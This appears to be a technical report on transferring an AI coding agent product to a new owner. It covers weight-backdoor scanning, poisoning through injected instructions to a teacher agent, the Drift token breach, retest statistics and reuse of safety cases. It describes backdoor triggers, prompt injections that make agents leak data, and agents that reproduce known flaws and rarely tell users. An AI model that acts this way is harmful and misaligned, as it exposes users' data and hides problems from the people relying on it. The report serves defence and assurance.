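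False alarms can make a good detector useless. Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights, which learns what normal activity looks like in a fine-tuned model and flags anything unusual. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. According to Khilar, the method's developers had reported false alarms of 1% or less. The results differed because the examples of normal activity weren't similar enough to the agent's real work. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that identified all three backdoored models in its first test but also marked all five clean ones as "suspicious".

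A recipient who has the training data can search that too, but general-purpose safety filters are poor at detecting poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues ran four such filters on data they had poisoned directly, and none caught more than 8% of the malicious examples. One flagged about half of the harmless τ-Bench examples, apparently because they contained addresses and credit card numbers.

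The meaning of a scan result also depends on how suspicious the model was before the scan. If one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind that Zeng and colleagues' detector looks for, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 97 false alarms and one real one. If the recipient already has reason to put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, an alarm raises it to about 51% and a pass lowers it to about 1%. A scan is therefore most useful on a file like Fernleaf-Shell, whose author and training data nobody can vouch for.

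### Whether to use the weights

The decision should depend on the scan, where the weights came from, and what the agent could do if someone triggered a backdoor. A *trusted base* here means an original model from a publisher the recipient has good reason to trust, with a file hash that matches the publisher's.

| What the recipient knows | A person checks every action | The agent acts alone or can reach credentials |
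|---|---|---|
| Every ancestor and dataset has a known source, and scans find nothing | Accept the weights | Accept them, but log actions and require approval for risky ones |
| An ancestor or dataset has an unknown source, and scans find nothing | Accept them for now, restrict permissions and replace them at the next retraining | Retrain from a trusted base; restrict permissions until then |
| A scan raises an alarm that nobody can explain | Restrict permissions and investigate | Don't release; retrain from a trusted base |
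| Someone has made the backdoor work | Don't release; retrain from a trusted base | Don't release; retrain from a trusted base |

Some scanners report a possible trigger, which makes an alarm easier to investigate. The recipient can put the reported words into ordinary tasks on an isolated machine with fake passwords and watch what the agent does. If the trigger works, training against it is a reasonable emergency repair for customers who already have the model. It isn't a good permanent fix, because the attacker may have installed other backdoors.

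The buyer should retrain the model even if every scan is clean, because nobody knows what data went into Fernleaf-Shell and Deskhand runs some terminal commands without user approval. The buyer can start from the file the makers saved before the merge, compress it and repeat the tests. This would lose little except whatever skill Fernleaf-Shell added.

Retraining can also restore a backdoor if the buyer reuses poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison a dataset without having access to it. They hid instructions in web pages and tool results that a teacher agent read while producing training examples. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and the student trained on those examples learned to do the same. When it encountered the same instructions, the student leaked data in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 92% of WebArena tasks, compared with 17% and 41% for an agent without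 that training. The buyer should therefore check Deskhand's 60,000 training examples for unexplained commands and web addresses before reusing them.

A trusted base model can itself have a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining data installed a backdoor that survived all the later training of a command-line agent. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request. Most recipients can't pretrain a model themselves, but they can prefer publishers that document where their data came from. Retraining from a trusted base still removes anything a later contributor added to the weights.

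Restricting an agent's permissions works even if no one finds the trigger. Zeng and colleagues note that a backdoor's potential damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do, since even one short command can download a larger attack. They recommend keeping credentials and production systems out of the agent's reach, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring approval before it runs risky commands or sends data elsewhere. For Deskhand, blocking connections to unfamiliar addresses would probably help most, because users who see dozens of approval requests a day may stop reading them. A recipient whose product runs on a hosted model can't scan or replace the weights, so these restrictions are its main defence.

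## Revoking old access and retesting the integrated agent

Restricting an agent's permissions works only if the recipient knows which permissions the agent already has. A company that buys an agent product often gets working keys to the product's customers' accounts on other services, like the tokens on Deskhand's servers.

Many such keys are *OAuth tokens*. A customer approves a list of permissions on the other service's website, and that service gives the product an access token, which usually expires within hours. It often also provides a refresh token, which the product can exchange for new access tokens for months or years. A thief who copies the refresh tokens and the product's own app credentials can also get new access tokens, without knowing any customer's password.

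### The Drift breach

Drift made a chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes sales leads to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, announced in February 2024 that it had bought Drift. Salesloft (2024) told Drift's customers that there was "no impact on the product or your price" and that it would keep offering integrations with other platforms.

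In August 2025, attackers used Drift's stored tokens to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Most dates below come from Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarizes an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, and from Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

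| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Salesloft announces that it has bought Drift |
| 22 March 2025 | The intrusion begins |
| March to June 2025 | The intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows |
| Exact date unpublished | The intruder enters Drift's Amazon cloud account and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August 2025 | The intruder copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts and, on 9 August, gets into email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
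| 20 August 2025 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke the tokens that connect Drift to Salesforce |
| 28 August 2025 | Google warns that the theft extends beyond Salesforce and advises customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised |
| 5 to 16 September 2025 | Salesloft takes Drift offline to secure it |

SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that the intruder got from GitHub to Amazon because Salesloft managed its deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could also reach the cloud account. This fits Mandiant's summary, in which the intruder used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied some from environment variables.

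Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published an unusually detailed account. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The intruder logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days counting records and learning the system's limits, and on 17 August exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. A chat window probably doesn't need permission to export support cases. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them. Customers sometimes paste such tokens into support tickets.

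According to Salesloft, all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of internet addresses, while the intruder connected through rented servers and the Tor anonymity network. A customer that had the list of addresses and accepted Drift's token only from them could have blocked the intruder. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that victims couldn't detect the theft because all the activity went through an app they had already approved.

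### How much the acquisition had to do with it

The public record doesn't show that the acquisition caused the breach. When CyberScoop reported on the investigation in September 2025, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, and Mandiant's closing summary doesn't explain it either.

Khayat's (2025) opinion column, *What the Salesloft Drift breaches reveal about 4th-party risk*, linked the thefts to the acquisition most directly, saying that "it appears" the attackers used old tokens that had been dormant for 18 months. Neither Salesloft nor Google has said so. The figure may just be the time between the purchase and the thefts, which was almost exactly 18 months. Cloudflare also describes using Drift on its website, which doesn't sound like a dormant connection.

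Salesloft had owned Drift for 13 months when the intrusion began, and could have used some of that time to reduce the number of stored tokens and limit what each one allowed. This might not have prevented the theft, since the intruder could have taken new tokens from the same place as old ones. But tokens that couldn't export support cases would have been much less useful to the intruder, and tokens for connections that customers had abandoned wouldn't have been there to take.

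Secureworks, a security company owned by Sophos, shut down its Drift account and every connected integration in April 2025, when the intruder was already in Salesloft's GitHub account. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) gives no reason for the shutdown, but reports that the thefts did not affect either company's Salesforce account. Sophos itself still used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce.

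A similar case may have followed in 2026, when attackers used stolen tokens to reach data belonging to customers of Snowflake, a data storage company. teiss names the suspected source as Anodot, an AI analytics company that Glassbox had bought in November 2025. The video company Vimeo confirmed it was among the victims, according to ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026). It isn't clear whether the tokens were issued before the purchase.

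### Finding and replacing old access

The recipient should start with a list of everything that gives the product, its staff or its users' agents access to something:

| Kind of access | Where to look | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens for customers' accounts | The product's token database, and its app registration at each outside service | The recipient or the outside service |
| API keys that customers created for the product | The product's settings, on its servers and customers' machines | The customer, at the outside service |
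| Code-hosting access | Staff, guests, personal access tokens and automated workflows | The recipient |
| Cloud and deployment secrets | Repositories, build settings and environment variables | The recipient |
| Secrets inside ordinary text | Support tickets, logs and the agent's saved conversations | Whoever issued each secret, once the recipient tells them |
| Saved approvals, such as "always allow this command" | Customers' machines | The recipient, through an update |

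The last column matters because the recipient can't do all of this alone. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens by changing the app keys it managed centrally. But it had to ask customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys to revoke those keys.

TruffleHog, a free scanner for secrets in text, finds many common kinds of key. Google recommended it to Drift's customers, and Cloudflare found signs that the intruder had used it too. An agent's saved conversations are worth scanning as well as support tickets, because a coding agent may have printed a password file while fixing something else.

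The next step is to revoke old access. In a planned transfer, the recipient should first remove unknown people and workflows from the code-hosting account, then change the cloud and deployment secrets, and only then replace customers' tokens. If Salesloft had issued new tokens in May 2025 while the intruder's guest user was still in GitHub, the intruder might have collected those too. During an active theft, the recipient should revoke customers' tokens immediately, even though it may have to replace them again later.

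Revoking all old access is safer than revoking only the tokens that look stolen. Salesloft's early notices told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the breach hadn't affected them. Eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working, Google warned about every Drift integration. The stolen tokens also worked for Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025).

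The replacement credentials should grant fewer permissions than the old ones. Deskhand needs to read tickets and propose code changes, but not to delete repositories or manage users. The developers can check a few months of logs to see which permissions the product has used, then try removing the others on a test account. Where a service supports it, the new token should work only from the recipient's servers.

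OAuth makes it hard to reduce a product's permissions without involving the customer. The product can use its refresh token to request an access token with fewer permissions, but the refresh token keeps all the permissions the customer originally granted, so anyone who stole it could still request the full set. To get a narrower refresh token, the recipient normally has to send the customer through the approval screen again.

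Asking again is also fairer to customers, who gave their permission to a different company. The request should name the new owner, list the permissions with a reason for each, and give the date when the old connection will stop working. The recipient should revoke each customer's old token once that customer reconnects, and revoke any remaining tokens on the stated date.

Some customers will ignore the message, and a few will discover on that date that an overnight job has failed. A buyer trying to keep customers calm after a deal will be tempted to avoid this disruption. But the customers who never reconnect are often those who had stopped using the product, so their tokens carried risk with no benefit. Avoiding the disruption can also leave customers worse off later. In August 2025, Drift's customers had to reconnect Salesforce without notice, and a few weeks later they lost the whole product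 for 11 days.

The recipient should then try one old token of each kind. Some services let an access token work until it expires, even after someone has revoked the refresh token, so revocation may have succeeded even if an old token still works in the first hour, but it has failed if the token works the next day.

Approvals saved on customers' machines are easier to forget. A user who allowed Deskhand to run `git` commands without asking was trusting a particular model and approval check. If the recipient replaces either, the first update should clear these approvals and prompt the user again.

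Someone who forks Deskhand's editor gets no customer tokens, but the code may still contain the originator's app ID, update address and crash-report address. If the fork's developers keep the app ID, their users will be approving the originator's app, which the originator can disable at any time.

### Replaying the known attacks

By this stage the product has new tokens, repairs written by different people, and perhaps a new model. The recipient should therefore rerun every attack from the originator's record on the build it intends to release, under each model and each permission setting that customers can choose.

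Suppose Deskhand's fetch tool now asks the user before it contacts an unfamiliar site. That stops the known data leak for anyone who reads the question. If Deskhand also has an "approve everything" mode, users in that mode never see the question, and their data can leak again.

Changing the model can reopen a flaw in much the same way. Under one default setting in Google's Antigravity, the main obstacle to running a stranger's script was the model's tendency to refuse, and another model might not refuse. The recipient may not get to choose when the model changes. OpenAI, for example, gave Cursor notice that it would stop supplying its models.

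For each attack that fails, testers should record what stopped it. If the scaffold blocked the action, replacing the model probably won't let the attack through. If the model declined, the flaw is still there, and the attack could succeed with a different model. Testers can run the attacks on a copy of the unrepaired product to check that they still work in the test setup.

The number of runs grows quickly. Suppose Deskhand's record contains 30 attacks, and the buyer offers three models and two permission settings. Twelve of the attacks, such as reading a file outside the project, test only the code, so a tester can call the tool directly once under each setting. The other 18 depend on how the model responds, so they need testing under all six combinations of model and setting. That makes 108 tests, and the buyer has to repeat each one many times.

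### How many attempts are enough

If an agent fails in a share *p* of attempts, the chance that it gets through one attempt safely is 1 − *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent attempts safely, so that the tester misses the problem completely, is:

```
(1 - p)^n
```

For a failure rate of 2%, 148 attempts leave a 5.03% chance of missing it and 149 leave a 4.93% chance. A tester who wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure therefore needs 149 attempts. Here are the numbers for other rates:

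| True failure rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

By the same formula, if 100 attempts produce no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

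A short test can show that a repair helped without showing that it helped enough. Deskhand's model originally obeyed hidden instructions in 31 of 200 attempts (15.5%). If a tester repairs it and then sees no failures in 20 attempts, the repair almost certainly helped, because the old model would have passed all 20 only about 3% of the time. But 20 clean attempts are also consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

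The tester should choose the number of attempts and the pass mark before starting, rather than dismiss one failure in 149 attempts as a fluke and run another 149. To allow one failure and still rule out a 2% failure rate, the tester must plan 236 attempts from the beginning.

Running each of Deskhand's 108 tests 149 times requires 16,092 runs. Even then, if every combination had a true failure rate of 2%, the buyer would expect about five of them to show no failures by chance. A buyer who can't do that many runs should concentrate on the default settings and on attacks that reach credentials, and use smaller samples elsewhere.

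Passing the retest with a 2% attack success rate does not make the product safe, because an attacker who plants instructions in 50 tickets would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

All these figures assume independent attempts. If the agent remembers earlier sessions, one refusal can influence the next attempt, so testers should reset it each time. If they turn off the model's random variation, they may learn no more from 149 runs than from one. And if they repeat 15 wordings about ten times each, they learn much more about those wordings than about others.

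### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the assumption

The formula treats each attack as a random draw from a fixed set, whereas a real attacker keeps revising an attack based on the results, then uses only the version that worked.

If there were 1,000 ways to word a planted instruction, and Deskhand's agent always obeyed one and always ignored the other 999, a tester who picked wordings at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding the failure on each attempt and an 86% chance of missing it in 149 attempts. An attacker could install Deskhand at home, try all 1,000, and then use the one that works every time. The tester's estimate of 0.1% therefore wouldn't measure the danger to customers.

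Roo Code's approval check shows the same problem in ordinary code. After the July 2025 fix, a tester could have replayed the line-break attack thousands of times and seen the check block it every time, but an attacker using stored variables would still have got past it.

Replaying old attacks is therefore a good way to check whether old repairs still work, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often a new attacker will succeed. For that, the recipient needs testers who try to break this particular build, with access to the source code and the list of repairs, and permission to change their attacks as they go. They should report how long they spent and the best attack they found, as well as an average success rate. "Two testers found nothing in three weeks" sounds weaker than a confidence interval, but it describes how well the build resists new attacks. The recipient should add every attack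 that works to the replay list.

### Old flaws in new code

Once the product is running, the recipient will want to add to it, probably with coding agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these agents copy security flaws from the code around them.

The first experiment had 96 tasks, made from 24 web applications in four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new application in a folder next to several finished ones, which it could read but didn't need for the job. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each finished application and counted how many of the agent's applications worked and passed every security test.

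Across three models, insecure neighbours lowered that share by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with working alone, and secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4 points. The difference between the two conditions was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.5 points.

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects and produced a much larger effect. The researchers removed code that had once contained a known memory flaw and asked the agent to write it again. They made 20 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included a safety check.

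Five models produced secure code 25 to 49 percentage points less often when similar existing code was insecure, an average drop of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. In one example, it read a neighbouring file with similar logic and included a bounds check only if that file had one.

These 20 pairs probably exaggerate the danger in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately chose places with similar code nearby. They also counted an answer as working if the project built, which is a loose test. But the comparison within each pair is fair, and an acquired codebase has many places where one tool resembles another.

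Prompts changed the size of the effect. In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the repository's structure and style increased it to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, reduced it to between 11 and 32. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure.

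In the web tasks, the warning prompt brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbours but didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made agents less likely to benefit from secure neighbours, so it seems to have made them rely less on existing code, whether secure or not. A recipient who uses a prompt like this as a safeguard should retest it whenever the model changes.

When asked afterwards whether their vulnerable C or C++ code contained any bugs, three models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. Yet the agents had rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of cases, and three of the five models never did.

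That makes a separate review step worthwhile, though at that rate it would still miss about three flaws in ten. Fixing the old code first looks better, because it removes the bad example and can replace it with a good one.

Deskhand's developers should fix the fetch tool before asking an agent to write an upload tool. They should also search for every other place with the same mistake, since agents could copy any that remain. If they put the corrected approval check in one shared function, new tools can call that function instead of containing their own copy of the check.

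A severe flaw in a feature that no user can reach is harmless today, but leaving it until later is risky because an agent can read the flawed code and write something similar in a feature that everyone uses. If nobody needs the unreachable feature, deleting it is the easiest repair. Otherwise the recipient should fix the flaw before agents start work on that part of the code.

Sun and colleagues tested one change at a time, so nobody has measured how quickly flaws build up over months of changes. The first months after a takeover are probably the riskiest, because the new developers don't know the code and "follow the existing style" is the obvious thing to tell an agent. Until the inherited flaws are gone, the developers would do better to tell the agent to follow a few named files that someone has checked.

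## Deciding whether the safety case still holds

After the repairs and retests, the recipient still has to decide whether the product is safe enough to release. The originator already made that decision once, and a careful one recorded the reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Reusing the safety case would save the recipient months, but some of the argument may depend on the people who ran the product, who may not come with it.

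### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. This is how Deskhand's might look:

| Part | What it contains | In Deskhand's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | Attackers misuse no more than one customer's token a year |
| Arguments | Claims that together imply that the product meets the objectives | Few planted instructions work, an approval question stops most of those, and an engineer catches some of the rest |
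| Evidence | The tests, logs and reviews behind each claim | 149 attacks without a failure, a trial of the approval question, six months of logs |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | This version, with its default settings, on the company's own servers, for small web-design firms |

Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until they are persuaded otherwise. Good test results are not a safety case without an explanation of why they are enough to show that the system is safe.

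The scope of the safety case matters most in a transfer. Buhl and colleagues recommend listing which changes the case already covers and which require a new version. In one sketch, they allow for a year of scaffolding improvements and for extra training worth about 10% of pretraining compute. Cursor said that only a quarter of the total compute for Composer 2 went into the base model. If so, its extra training would have exceeded that 10% limit many times over.

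*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) says a safety case should also list the events that trigger a reassessment, such as model updates, jumps in capability, new uses and new information about threats. A change of owner isn't among its examples, but it often brings several of these events at once.

To find out whether a claim still holds after a transfer, the recipient can ask what changes would make it false. Some claims depend only on the *artefact* (the files themselves). Others depend on the *configuration* (the prompts, settings and permissions), the *operator* (the people who run the product and their routines) or the *setting* (who uses it, who attacks it and what they could damage). Many depend on more than one of these.

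### Five claims about Deskhand

Suppose that a company that sells software to hospitals licenses Deskhand's code and weights. It will write its own system prompt, run its own servers and offer the agent to hospitals' programmers. None of Deskhand's staff will join it. The originator hands over a safety case with five main claims:

| Claim | Depends on | Evidence | After the licence deal |
|---|---|---|---|
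| The file tool can't write outside the project folder | Artefact | Code review and direct tests | Survives if the licensee ships the tool unchanged |
| The model obeys fewer than 2% of planted instructions | Artefact and configuration | No failures in 149 attempts | Needs new evidence, because the system prompt is different |
| The approval question stops nine in ten attempts to send a token to a new site | Configuration and setting | A trial with customers | Needs new evidence, because hospital administrators can switch the question off |
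| An engineer cancels half of all stolen tokens before anyone uses them | Operator | Six months of logs | Lapses, because the engineer stays with the originator |
| A stolen token exposes one small firm's website code | Setting | The customer list | Lapses, because the new customers are hospitals |

The claim about the file tool is the easiest to keep, because the licensee can check it in minutes by comparing hashes and repeating the tests. The licensee should still ask which operating systems the tests covered, since two agents in the Cline family checked Windows commands with a parser designed for Unix.

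The 2% figure describes one model with one prompt and one set of tools, so changing the prompt means running the 149 attempts again. Fine-tuning the model gives the licensee another reason to retest, because it can erode safety, as Han and Takahashi warn.

Claims about the operator are easy to miss because they can look like claims about the product. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example from a hypothetical case on cyberattacks: the maximum time to detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline is seven days. Nobody could check that by testing the weights, because it depends on who is on duty, what they watch and whether they have the authority to switch the system off.

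The last claim no longer holds, even though the leak would be identical, because a token that once gave access to a florist's website might now give access to a hospital's appointment system.

Losing one claim can do more damage to the conclusion than you would expect, because the barriers multiply. Suppose attackers plant 1,000 instructions a year among the originator's customers. The licensee has ten times as many customers and attracts ten times as many attacks. Taking each claim at its limit, the expected number of misused tokens per year is:

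```
originator:   1,000 x 0.02 x 0.1 x 0.5 =  1
licensee:    10,000 x 0.02 x 0.1 x 1   = 20
```

This assumes the licensee repeats both tests and gets exactly the same results. The originator's evidence would still be accurate, but the number of misused tokens would be 20 times higher than the objective allows.

The calculation also assumes that each barrier fails independently, which is optimistic. An instruction that fools the model may also lead it to ask a question that fools the user, like Antigravity's request to generate a "visual debug token". In that case the approval question stops fewer than nine in ten.

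If the hospital software company bought Deskhand's maker, the claim about the engineer could still hold, if the engineer stayed and had time to read the logs. Someone who forked Deskhand's editor would be in much the same position as the licensee, but probably wouldn't have the safety case.

### How offshore and nuclear operators hand over

Older industries have rules for changing the operator of something dangerous. In UK waters, the company responsible for an oil or gas installation is its *duty holder*, and it needs a safety case that the regulator has accepted. According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal (‘CAP’) Industry User Guidance Asset Transfer* (2026), the incoming duty holder requests the transfer, normally at least three months ahead. The current duty holder makes sure the regulator has the latest safety case, then accepts or rejects the request.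 If it accepts, the incoming duty holder submits a *material change* to the case.

Under regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), as originally made, a safety case revision that makes a material change has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Moving a production installation to a new location counts as a material change, even if the equipment stays the same. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the industry trade body OEUK, quotes the regulator's general test, which is whether the change affects the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. Material changes can therefore involve the setting or the operator as well as the equipment, and the test covers significant changes in management. A company that takes over an installation revises the existing case and doesn't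 have to write a new one.

The UK's nuclear rules are stricter about a change of operator. A site licence can't pass from one company to another, so the new operator has to apply for its own. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Relicensing* puts the assessment at a few months if only the site boundary moves, and more than a year if several things change at once.

According to ONR's *The Processing of Applications for Relicensing Existing Licensed Nuclear Sites* (2022), a new company taking over a site has to show that it will control the site day to day, understands the hazards, has enough competent staff and can supervise its contractors. It can often keep the previous operator's emergency plans and compliance arrangements. Inspectors put most of their effort into whatever is changing.

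Hunterston B, a Scottish nuclear power station that stopped generating in 2022, went through this process when EDF handed it to the state-owned Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS). The regulator, ONR, announced NRS's application in March 2025 (*Regulator receives application for dutyholder change at Hunterston B*), and the new licence took effect on 1 April 2026.

EDF removed the fuel first, then wrote a new safety case for the site. ONR's *Hunterston B Power Station Post Defuelling Safety Case* (2025) explains that EDF based its standard for the case on one NRS already used, so that the case would be familiar to NRS on arrival. The government's announcement, *Two weeks to go* (2026), lists 246 staff, thousands of records and more than 20 contracts due to move with the site. Before the transfer, EDF and NRS planned the training that staff would need to meet NRS's standards. Inspectors returned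 in June and judged that the new organisation could do the work, according to ONR (2026).

EDF inherited a weakness when it borrowed NRS's standard, which left out severe faults expected less than once in 10,000 years. The regulator's own threshold was ten times stricter. EDF kept NRS's cut-off because changing it made no difference at a site without fuel. ONR's inspectors agreed that the safety case was adequate, but they recorded the difference because it might matter in later cases. Six more stations are due to follow Hunterston B.

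A recipient of an agent product could copy this division of labour. The safety of Deskhand's file tool is a separate question from whether the hospital software company can run Deskhand, and good test results are evidence only about the tool.

### Reusing DeepMind's safety case

Researchers have made at least one detailed attempt to reuse an AI developer's safety case at another company. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals that the people in charge don't share. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to apply that argument to RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people.

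DeepMind's safety case didn't fit RobotCorp's situation, because its claim covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. As Barrett and colleagues put it, a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The threshold for harm was also too high. Barrett and colleagues take DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to avoid losses above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. DeepMind's argument also had unresolved weaknesses, such as the possibility that tools, memory and a scaffold would give the model abilities it lacked in the tests.

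Barrett and colleagues dropped an inherited assumption, that oversight that works on human employees would work equally well on an AI, because nobody had measured it. They replaced it with a claim RobotCorp could test: that its code review catches at least a set share of deliberately harmful changes written by an adversary at least as good as the company's best reviewer. Automated checks would cover every change and run on machines the agent can't alter.

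They tied this claim to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it until it passes the tests again. This arrangement would also suit an acquirer of Deskhand. Customers could keep using the agent after the deal closed, with someone approving each change, while the new owner reran the tests.

RobotCorp's argument is still a plan. A small team developed it over 12 weeks to inform a decision on whether to keep funding the work, and gathered no evidence for the new controls. RobotCorp also differs from a product's new owner because it is a customer whose supplier is still in business. The difference is small for a licensee like the hospital software company, which, like RobotCorp, gets the technology without the people who oversaw it.

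### Stating assumptions in advance

Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently supply safety cases that customers can build into their own. They recommend following the practice of other industries, including a method from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles.

A brake sensor supplier, for example, may not know which cars will use its sensor. Under ISO 26262, the supplier can develop it as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier makes assumptions about how a car will use the sensor, shows that the sensor is safe under those assumptions, and lists them for the carmaker. The carmaker, as the *integrator*, has to check each assumption against the actual car. If one is false, somebody has to change the car or the sensor, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

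*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses the example of a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. A manufacturer of mobile robots might assume that the reports are free of certain errors. The component's supplier then has to support that assumption in its own safety case, so both companies can inspect the point where the two arguments connect.

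Deskhand's originator could give the hospital software company a similar list:

- The 2% figure applies to this model file, this system prompt and these six tools. The licensee should compare all three with what it plans to ship and repeat the test if any differ.
- Every user sees the approval question. The licensee should find out which settings an administrator can change.
- Someone reads the logs each working day and has the authority to cancel tokens. The licensee should name that person, then run a strange command and time the response.
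- Customers keep no medical records where the agent can reach them. The licensee already knows that this is false, so it has to restrict the agent's access or write a new argument.

Writing this list might take the originator a day, and it would be more useful to the licensee than another hundred pages of test results. However, the originator can list only the assumptions it has noticed.

### Ariane 5

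On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The account below follows the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5's inertial reference system measured the rocket's position and movement. Its design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, particularly the software. One function aligned the system before launch and was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let operators restart an interrupted countdown without a delay of 45 minutes or more, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the developers kept it for commonality, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

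This function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't go above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error when converted. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four. They reasoned that the other three, including this one, were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

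Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the value became too large to convert, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The claim "This value cannot overflow" depended on the rocket's trajectory, which is part of the setting rather than the software, so comparing the two versions of the code would have shown nothing wrong. Checking the claim against Ariane 5's trajectory could have exposed the error, but the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. The specification also omitted the limits within which the unit would work. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 acceleration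 would have revealed the failure, but in the full flight simulations engineers had replaced the real units with software models.

The backup failed for a similar reason. Two identical units protect well against a random hardware fault, but they don't protect against a mistake in their shared design. An agent with two approval checks built on the same faulty parser has the same problem.

The new setting was enough to break the safety argument, even though no company changed hands and the project partners had full access to the original design. The warning is stronger for licensees, who usually face a new setting without that access.

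ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a recommendation to run complete tests with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible. For Deskhand, that would mean running the attacks on the finished installer, with tickets that look like a hospital's.

### Three positions on what transfers

Writers on AI safety cases mostly discuss changes to a system rather than changes of owner. Barrett and colleagues, who discuss a customer, come closest to covering a change of owner. The positions below are therefore partly inferred from writing about new models, new settings and new users.

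There is a reasonable argument that the safety case transfers with the asset, although a buyer in a hurry will also want to believe it. The same weights, with the same prompt and tools, behave in the same way whoever owns them, and discarding the case wastes what the originator learned. EDF wrote Hunterston B's safety case with a transfer in mind, and offshore companies revise the existing case rather than replace it. In AI, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) supports a limited version of this view, arguing that some risks, such as a model repeating sensitive training data, are easier to control in the model than separately in every product built on it.

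The drawback is that the recipient adopts a conclusion without checking its basis. If RobotCorp had adopted DeepMind's case, it would have accepted a harm threshold 100 times higher than its own. A defender of the position could fairly reply that DeepMind's case never applied to RobotCorp, so the mistake was failing to read the scope. But that reply limits the position to deals in which everything in the scope stays the same. A share purchase that leaves Deskhand's staff, servers, settings and customers in place would qualify, at least until the new owner starts making changes.

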